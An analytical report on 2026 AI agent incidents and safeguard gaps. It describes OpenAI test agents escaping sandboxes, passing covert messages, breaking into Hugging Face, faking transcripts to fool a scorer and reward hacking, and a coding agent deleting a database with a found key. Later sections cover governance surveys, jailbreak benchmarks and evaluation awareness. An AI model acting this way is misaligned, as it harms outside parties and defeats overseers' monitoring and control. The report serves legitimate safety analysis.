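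OpenAI kept each agent in a sandbox meant to block its access to the internet and to other agents. The agents could install software only through an internal package service, which had its own internet connection. Security tools monitored the network. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the test lacked several safeguards used in the company's public products, including filters against dangerous requests and automatic review of risky actions.

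Leaving out the filters made sense because the test couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. That reason didn't apply to monitoring, which could have raised an alarm without changing any agent's score. OpenAI already had programs that look for misconduct in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but OpenAI didn't run one on this test.

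The problem had started two months earlier, during training. The dates below come from OpenAI's blog post and longer technical report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in the package service, then reached the internet | A team at OpenAI saw both in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Staff traced an alert to the test but let it run |
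| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Created a new message board, regained internet access and found login details of Hugging Face users | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 13–19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test |

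OpenAI's staff therefore saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in. In June, the responders worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. The leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the board, so they treated the failure as a security fault in one service. Agents had a new board running a day after testing resumed.

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It found out only because they had also attacked OpenAI's systems and set off an alert.

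Defense One (2026) reports that when Hugging Face's engineers tried to analyse the attack with OpenAI's tools, the tools' protections against misuse blocked them. The engineers used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### What outside investigators found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

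Their apparent motive was to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general method for working out the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the following days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate, and hoped that other test runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from this work.

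OpenAI gives more weight to agents searching online for solutions, but the investigators' explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags. However, both explanations rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can leave out what drives a decision, as it did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments.

Once the attack was under way, most agents on the board joined it, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been there for at least four hours. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

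Some agents also falsified their own records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. Wijk and colleagues saw only small trials of this technique, apparently aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. Any monitor that relies on a false record will miss what the agent really did.

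### What the investigation left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions and a period ending on 13 July. They excluded how well the safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether OpenAI's investigation and repairs were adequate. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The agents took over OpenAI's research computers after the agreed period, and, as Platformer points out, little is public about what they did next.

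The investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI could also redact unpublished information from their report, but the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The amount of text was another obstacle. More than a thousand very long transcripts were too many for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that the model accounted for about 5% of the activity. If a model tends to excuse behaviour like its own, its analysis will understate the misconduct.

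### A deleted database

Agents can do serious damage in ordinary business use too. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it had a login problem. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete what it took to be test data.

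The company had created the key for a much narrower purpose, but the key allowed its holder to delete anything. The hosting provider's system deleted the data without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same place as the data. The provider later recovered the data.

The deletion involved only one agent, which didn't have to discover an unknown software flaw. A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion, and separate backups would have made it a minor problem. The agent's decision to use a key nobody had given it is harder to fix. It resembles what the agents did at Hugging Face with the login details they found.

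Similar complaints followed in July. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises reports from several developers that the model had deleted their files without authorisation. OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand, but a warning protects users only if they also restrict what the agent can delete.

### More cases come to light

After the break-in, OpenAI set up a public page for cases in which its models had acted against their instructions or without authorisation. It published six cases in September 2026, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company also introduced a new internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By mid-October, the page listed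 19 cases, including the four mentioned earlier.

Those four cases all date from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that doubts about whether this was ethical appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning. In the other critical case, a model looking up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them. A third model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet it had found, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

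OpenAI was slow to disclose another case, in which agents had used a German wiki as a message board since late May. According to SiliconANGLE, a wiki moderator spotted the agents' edits in June and started deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on the site on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day, which suggests someone at the company had noticed. OpenAI explained that it had historically treated such behaviour "largely as a research question". The head of a watchdog group told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws don't cover such events, so OpenAI could choose when to disclose the case.

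Anthropic has had similar problems. The tens of thousands of logged agent incidents that Axios reported came from reviews at both companies. One of Anthropic's recent models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

That case and the Hugging Face break-in are now an early test of the European Union's AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI companies on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing'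 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could still open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May, June and early July are directly relevant to that claim.

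### Why the safeguards failed

Permissions were too broad in both the break-in and the database deletion. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package service, which they used to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Some Hugging Face users had left their login details exposed on the internet, and these let the agents add material to the platform as well as read it.

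Isolation also depended too much on the package service, which was connected to both the internet and every agent's sandbox, so weaknesses in it defeated two barriers at once. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but the agents found previously unknown flaws, which tests can easily miss.

The third cause is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks and rewards it for successful results. If the scoring program misses a cheat, training rewards the cheat too. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted by Forlini, suspects that this happened with OpenAI's agents, because a program that overlooks cheating "pays out anyway". OpenAI's findings support him. The company re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that the training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more common during the run.

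The same training can teach a model to keep trying when it can't solve a task. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some tasks have no legitimate solution. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that had learned to report an impossible task and stop would have had little reason to look for help elsewhere. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting impossible tasks and stopping.

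Monitoring failed partly because OpenAI didn't apply its best tools. The company found that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This finding probably overstates how well the monitor would have worked, because OpenAI had improved its methods for spotting such behaviour after studying this incident. In October 2026 METR announced that two testers had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

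OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, but its staff let the test continue, so a better monitor would not have been enough. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer have to prove that something is wrong before stopping it.

### Engineering faults or unreliable goals?

OpenAI describes the break-in as "an outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If that is right, engineers can prevent a repeat by removing these conditions and closing the gaps in isolation and monitoring. The best evidence for this view is a test OpenAI built afterwards. In it, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that normally surround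 ChatGPT.

The other explanation is that training didn't reliably give the models the goals their developers intended. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this view in his newsletter, thezvi, commenting on an OpenAI disclosure of alignment problems. He considers outside controls a useful second line of defence, but argues that a model that gets around its restrictions to finish a task already has the wrong goals. Researchers who studied the break-in also think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

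Several facts support this second reading. Agents often recognised that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. They did this outside hacking tests too, in tasks as different as filling in a spreadsheet, finding hospital data and making a payment. The behaviour also appeared in more than one model. On 19 July a second internal model, whose later stages of training had been different, used material that the first had left behind to regain control of the package service.

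A strong habit of finishing the task, almost regardless of the consequences, would explain most of what the agents did. Their behaviour doesn't look like a settled plan against people, since some refused to join, others argued about which tactics were acceptable, and the investigators rarely saw signs that they intended to deceive humans.

Both readings can be true, since faulty isolation explains how agents could reach Hugging Face and training explains why they tried. Both problems matter more when a company runs many agents. As an invented example, suppose one agent in 10,000 would start an attack like this, and a company launches 20,000 agents in a test. If the agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is about 86%. Safeguards that make each agent a hundred times less likely to do so cut that chance to about 2%. But if the company runs 50 such tests, the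 chance of at least one attack across all of them is about 63%.

One agent's discovery was enough for the break-in at Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents copied it from the message board. Better engineering would very probably have prevented that break-in, and it makes each agent much safer. But as companies run more agents, the remaining tendency to act without permission matters more, and only better training can remove it.

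Researchers could measure how strong that tendency is by giving the same model solvable tasks, explicit permission to stop and no contact with other agents, then counting how often it still exceeded its authority. If it almost never did, the problem would lie mainly in the conditions of the original test.

### More events or more searching?

The many disclosures in September and October 2026 mostly reflect more searching. Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, and the company found many of them months later, when it went back through its records. It reviewed millions of past runs after the break-in. Even the cluster in May and June could partly reflect where investigators looked hardest.

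Lists compiled outside the companies have the same weakness. METR has documented dozens of incidents at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 of its cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have more cases only because it published more detail at the time. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

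Some evidence also suggests a real increase. OpenAI applied its monitors to a training run that contributed to the main model and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent as training went on. More searching can't easily explain this, because OpenAI measured a rate rather than a count and examined the whole run afterwards. But it chose the run because the resulting model had misbehaved, so the trend may not be typical of other models.

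Detection now seems faster, which by itself adds to the number of known incidents. The most recent case on OpenAI's page dates from 6 October, when a model the company uses as an automatic grader tried to submit false reports on an evaluation. OpenAI disclosed it within ten days, whereas the June cases took months.

A company could separate the two effects by running the same version of its monitor on a random sample of its agents' work every month and publishing the number of violations per million tasks.

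## Are the safeguards that organisations describe in place?

Many safeguards are only partly in place. Most companies that use AI have a policy on it, but the average company hasn't yet put all the necessary practices into operation. AI developers have kept some of their public promises and weakened others, and they disclose too little for outsiders to check the rest. The gap is partly due to commercial incentives and probably also to a shortage of skills.

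### From a written policy to a working practice

Stanford HAI's figures on company policies come from a survey of business leaders that it ran with the consulting firm McKinsey in 2024 and 2025. The survey covers several regions but not China. It places each company on a four-point scale of "maturity":

1. The company has developed basic responsible AI practices.
2. It is integrating those practices into the organisation.
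3. It has all the necessary practices in place.
4. Its practices are comprehensive, proactive and fully operational.

The average score was 2.3 in 2025, up from 2.0 the year before. Companies in Asia-Pacific averaged 2.5, those in Europe 2.3, and those in North America and Latin America 2.2. A typical company was therefore still introducing its safeguards, although the same average could come from a mix of companies that have finished and companies that have barely started. The scores are also based on leaders' accounts of their own companies, so they are probably too high.

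A company can write a policy while it is still at the first level, so the small share without one (11%) is weak evidence of working safeguards. Surveys that ask stricter questions find fewer organisations with a policy. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, found that 31% of European organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, according to Digitalisation World's *AI use is outpacing policy and governance, ISACA finds*.

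More organisations now tell BSI, Britain's national standards body, that they have specific arrangements for managing AI. The share with a programme for governing AI rose from 24% in BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025) to 38% in its *Human by Design* (2026). The share with a formal process for handling AI incidents rose from 29% in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*, to 47% in Mills (2026), *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*. BSI sells audits and certificates, so it gains when companies feel unprepared, but it had the same incentive in both years, which makes the improvement more believable.

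Companies that have dealt with incidents have become less satisfied with their responses. In Stanford HAI's survey, 67% rated their response as good or excellent in 2024, but only 42% did in 2025. They may have handled incidents worse, or learned enough to judge themselves more strictly.

### Risks that companies recognise

In the survey, leaders also reported which AI risks they considered relevant to their companies and which they actively mitigated. The table gives some of their answers for 2025. The last column is accurate only if every company that mitigates a risk also considers it relevant.

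| Risk | Considered relevant | Actively mitigated | Mitigated, as a share of relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |

Companies have made the most progress on inaccuracy, which only 55% were mitigating in 2024. But "actively mitigated" can mean anything from a single filter to a complete programme. Most companies said they were mitigating cybersecurity risks, for example, yet nearly all organisations in IBM's study that had AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls.

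Most leaders (70%) didn't consider unfairness a relevant risk, which is a bigger problem than the gap between the 30% who did and the 22% who were doing something about it. Some of the 70% are right, because a company that uses AI only to write software has few occasions to discriminate. Others may not have noticed any discrimination. Attention to fairness is also declining. In 2024, 34% of leaders considered it relevant and 29% were doing something about it.

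The widest gap, 15 percentage points, is for AI that acts autonomously or in ways nobody intended. Some companies may be avoiding this risk by limiting their use of AI agents. When Stanford HAI asked what stopped companies from using agents at full scale, 62% of leaders named security and risk concerns, far more than named any other obstacle.

### Do companies know whether their policies work?

In 2025, 25% of leaders said that responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents at their company, up from 17% a year earlier. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the policies worked. Suppose a company usually has two incidents a year. After a bad year with five, its managers adopt a policy, and the next year it has two again. They will probably credit the policy, although the number would have fallen anyway. To find out whether the policy helped, they would need to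 compare their company with similar ones that also had a bad year but adopted no policy.

The survey's own incident figures add to the doubt. Only 8% of companies reported an AI incident in 2024, and a company with none that year could not have had fewer in 2025. If the figures refer to single years, at most about 8% of companies could have seen a decline. The rest of the 25% may have compared 2025 with an earlier period, counted events too minor for the survey's definition, or guessed at incidents that the policy had prevented.

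It isn't clear from the survey whether incidents became more or less common. The share of companies with an incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those companies, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which Stanford HAI treats as an increase in incidents, but the share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%. If we take the middle of each range and count "ten or more" as ten, the average barely changed, from 4.1 incidents per affected company to 4.2.

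### Why one survey finds 8% and another 75%

In a BSI study published in October 2026, 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure within a year. Stanford HAI's figure was 8%, but the two surveys measured different things.

Stanford HAI used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. *Human by Design* repeats the 75% figure without defining "failure". A chatbot that quotes a customer the wrong price has failed in the ordinary sense, even if an employee corrects the mistake at once, but this would not be an incident in Stanford HAI's survey. Both figures can be right if about one in nine companies with a failure had one that caused recognised harm.

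A third survey fits this explanation. The accounting firm EY asked 975 executives at companies with annual sales above $1 billion about financial losses linked to AI risks. Nearly every company had suffered some, according to Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025). The causes included compliance failures and disruption to sustainability goals, which few people would call AI failures or incidents.

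The samples differ too. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets for *Human by Design* a year after Stanford HAI's second survey, by which time companies were using more agents. EY surveyed only large companies, which run more AI systems. If each system has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 23% for a company with five systems and 92% for a company with 50. A survey that counts companies that had a failure, rather than the failures themselves, will therefore make AI look less reliable as companies adopt more of it.

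BSI's figure is more useful to a manager who wants to know how likely trouble is. Stanford HAI's figure is closer to a measure of harm, but it is probably too low because companies mostly learn about harm to themselves.

### Promises by AI developers

Developers of the leading models make their promises in public, so outsiders can try to check them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting model weights from theft. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on how far its public statements and actions showed it had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

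A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company might guard its weights well and prefer not to explain how, since a detailed description would help a thief. It could still let an outside auditor confirm that the protection exists. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one.

By one measure, developers have also become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added questions and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. For example, if ten companies had stayed at 58 and three newcomers had scored 20, the average would have dropped to 49 without any company disclosing less. However, developers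 disclose little about what happens after they release a model, and researchers need that information to measure harm.

Developers also disclose little about their safety tests. When Stanford HAI compared seven leading models, almost all the developers had reported results on the same well-known tests of ability. For nine tests of safety and responsibility, most results were missing, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two. The companies do test their models internally, but they rarely publish the results in a form that allows comparison.

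The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices more widely. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks independent experts to grade nine developers in six areas on the American university scale, where 4.0 is an A. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in July 2026 with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. A year earlier, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave the same companies 2.64, 2.10 and 1.76. The improvements are small, and eWeek notes that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

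Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to the reviewers' findings reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company that openly withdraws a pledge hasn't broken it, so an audit that checks only current promises can show better compliance even as companies promise less.

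In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there are common standards to audit against. The accord is voluntary, but it improves on the 2023 commitments in one way, because the auditors will be able to see evidence that the companies don't publish.

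### Who pays for the harm?

Economists would expect companies to provide too few safeguards if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm. Society gains $8 million. But if the company bears only 10% of the harm, through lost customers and repairs, the safeguard saves it $1 million, which is less than it costs. If courts made the company pay for 30% of the harm, the safeguard would save it $3 million and be worth buying.

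Companies' answers to Stanford HAI roughly fit this explanation. They do most about inaccuracy and cybersecurity, which directly damage their own business, and much less about the environment. Liability could explain why twice as many companies mitigate privacy risks as fairness risks, even though a data leak mainly hurts the people whose data it exposes. European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide sales for breaking data protection law, and 60% of leaders said that this law influenced their AI practices. But companies may also do more about privacy because nearly all of them hold personal data, while fewer use AI to make decisions about people.

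The companies' budgets for responsible AI look small relative to their revenue. Among those with at least $30 billion in annual revenue, 41% expected to spend $25 million or more, and 18% less than $5 million. For a company of that size, $25 million is less than 0.1% of revenue.

More leaders named gaps in knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%, up from 51% in 2024) than limited resources (48%). Only 14% named a lack of support from executives, but that figure may be low because executives are unlikely to blame themselves. If the shortage of skills is real, stronger incentives would take time to work, because companies would first have to find or train people who know how to build the safeguards.

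### Competition

The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profits over safety. OpenAI's own rules make its safeguards depend partly on what its competitors do. In April 2025 it revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include publicly acknowledging the change.

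A developer may have a reasonable argument for such a clause. If it pauses while others continue, it loses its customers, and the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. Each developer might therefore accept a delay that applied to all of them but refuse to delay alone. That would explain why pledges to pause were among the first to weaken, because they are the hardest to keep while rivals carry on.

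The pressure seems weaker among companies that use AI but don't develop it. In BSI's 2025 research, 23% of leaders named pressure from competitors as a reason to invest in AI. In Stanford HAI's survey, 16% of respondents said responsible AI policies had slowed product launches, while 19% said the policies had sped them up. A clear policy can save time if staff no longer have to ask for a decision on every project.

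### Have liability and enforcement changed what companies do?

Companies introduced several safeguards soon after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations after families sued it. Both companies also faced heavy publicity, so it is unclear from the timing how much the threat of damages contributed.

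X's response to the sexualised images Grok generated is better evidence because it allows a comparison within one company. X applied some of its limits on such images only where they are illegal. The technology, the owner and the bad publicity were the same everywhere, so the law is the most likely reason for the difference.

A law has less effect if nobody enforces it, as with New York's audit law for hiring tools. Car regulators can press for recalls, which have led Waymo to change the software in its whole fleet several times, although some changes didn't fix the fault.

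Insurers could charge careful companies less, but for AI they mostly don't yet. Trout and colleagues explain that most of the risk from AI agents is covered "silently", by older policies for cyberattacks or professional mistakes that neither mention AI nor charge for it. In the example above, the company would buy the safeguard once courts made it pay for 30% of the harm. If a silent policy covers those payments at a fixed price, the insurer gets the $3 million saving and the company again has no reason to spend $2 million on the safeguard. The incentive returns only if the insurer lowers the premium for companies that have the safeguard.

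Insurers have to know which companies are careful. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to pay any damages itself, which may make it more careful. It can also leave victims without compensation if the policyholder can't pay. Trout and colleagues would prefer policies that cover AI explicitly and base the price on tests and safeguards.

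Trout and colleagues point to earlier successes. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. The Closed Claims Project later collected malpractice claims and used them to improve medical practice, which they credit with helping to cut deaths sharply. These cases show that insurers can improve safety when they share data about what went wrong. The cases are weaker evidence for AI, because electrical faults changed slowly enough for insurers to learn from past losses. Trout and colleagues themselves warn that records of past losses will lag behind AI agents, whose abilities are growing very fast.

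### The companies' case

Companies can reply that they already spend heavily. Springer Professional describes a survey in which responsible AI made up 25% of companies' total AI costs on average, and most executives wanted to increase the funding. This is compatible with the small budgets in Stanford HAI's survey because the 25% is a share of AI costs, not revenue. A company with $100 million in AI costs reaches that share by spending $25 million on responsible AI, however large its revenue is.

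The companies with the most advanced practices in that survey reported 39% lower costs per incident and 18% less severe damage. Responsible AI made up 21% of their AI spending, a smaller share than at the other companies. Good practice therefore doesn't seem to depend on the share alone, although companies with larger AI budgets may need a smaller share. The companies with the most advanced practices may also have had lower incident costs for other reasons, such as better IT departments.

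Companies also limit the AI they use and release. About 60% of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Anthropic gave up possible sales when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and Moonshot accepted a lower test score when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The American government has also prompted some delays and restrictions. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. If the government makes such requests of every leading developer, competition becomes a weaker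 argument against delay, because no company has to wait while its rivals go ahead.

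## Why do safeguards that pass tests fail in use?

Most tests of safeguards examine one model answering one prompt. They hardly cover ordinary questions, long conversations or several systems working together, which lead to many of the failures in use. Adding more safeguards often helps less than expected because different safeguards tend to miss the same cases, and human reviewers catch fewer mistakes than many rule-makers assume.

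### Running filters on real failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the moderation systems that companies use to block unsafe messages would have caught past chatbot failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, and kept 68 conversations with credible records of what the chatbot wrote. They wrote a safe version of each conversation, with an acceptable answer, and ran both versions through ten moderation systems. For comparison, they asked three general-purpose language models to do the same job using a list of hazards. The table shows some of the results.

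| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Safe conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a list of hazards | 51 | 2 |
| GPT-4o with a list of hazards | 61 | 5 |

The ten moderation systems caught between 10% and 76% of the failures. LLM Guard caught the most but also flagged half of the safe conversations, so a company would struggle to use it without adjustment.

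False information was the most common problem, appearing in more than a third of the incidents. A filter for hateful or violent language won't catch a polite, well-written falsehood. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, no part of the system compared its answer with the airline's real policies.

The general-purpose models did better, partly because they could follow a whole conversation. They also had an advantage because Le Jeune and colleagues had derived the list of hazards from the same incidents. GPT-4o had drafted the safe versions, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

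The results don't show what share of all harmful answers these filters stop. The sample contains only answers that reached a user, so any filter already in use had let them through. If a chatbot generates 1,000 harmful answers and its filter blocks 900, running the same filter on the remaining 100 would catch none, even though it had stopped 90% of the total. The filters in the study also date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer ones.

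### Good grades that fall under attack

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how well chatbots avoid unsafe answers. Stanford HAI reports that most systems earned "good" or "very good" grades in ordinary use, but nearly every score dropped in the first version of a companion test that used jailbreaks.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of eight open-weight models. Each model received 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The disguises raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crimes, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, the largest increase of any category. A test using only plain requests would have made the models look safest in that category.

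The newer test no longer supports the claim that every model does worse under attack, because three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers when requests were disguised. Those three may have detected the jailbreaks, or they may have failed to interpret the disguised requests. A model that refuses anything resembling a known jailbreak will do well on this test but could still give unsafe answers when a new one is used.

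An AI judge scored the answers, which adds uncertainty. On a sample that humans had also rated, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark itself, because it flagged less than 37.9% of all answers there, but its actual error rate is unknown. If it made more false alarms on answers to disguised requests, part of the measured increase isn't real.

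### When one safeguard weakens another

A safeguard can also pass its own test while making something else worse. Stanford HAI describes a 2024 study in which Kemmerzell and Schreiner trained programs to classify pictures of faces. They protected the people in the pictures with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide whose data the program learned from. Privacy improved, but fairness declined and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points.

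A safeguard's side effects can harm particular people. In a 2025 study by Wasif and colleagues, hospitals jointly trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease. Stronger privacy protection reduced its accuracy by 14.8 points, and missed diagnoses rose by 21.4% at hospitals with less data. The safeguard would still have passed a test that measured only privacy.

Some methods avoid most of the conflict. Encryption kept fairness more stable in the hospital study, though it needed two to three times as much computing power. In the study of faces, more varied training images improved accuracy and robustness with only small losses in privacy and fairness. Both studies concern specialised systems, so these effects may differ in size for chatbots.

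### Tests that cover too little

Ordinary, ambiguous prompts can cause more failures than the hostile prompts testers often concentrate on. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), which reports 4,276 evaluations of AI output, unclear borderline prompts led to failures more often than deliberate attacks did.

Other failures involve how people use a model, which a test of its answers can't reveal. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children by the failure most directly linked to the harm. It attributed 779 (59%) to the product's design, the institution using it or the rules around it, and 196 (15%) to the model's errors. It attributed most of the rest to misuse.

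Le Jeune and colleagues, by contrast, blamed flaws in the model for 76% of their incidents. They included only chatbot conversations, while Jiao and colleagues also covered areas such as school security and fake images. The classifications are also debatable. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of context, but a developer could reasonably call it a failure of the model. The two people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the type of failure, so the 59% is a rough estimate.

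### Models that recognise a test

A test result can also mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Depending on the model, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use was between 76% and 89%. Guessing would give 50%. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than the same company's older ones.

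This shows what models can do when asked, but not whether they notice a test unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 remarked on being tested in about 9% of transcripts. It may have recognised the test in others without saying so.

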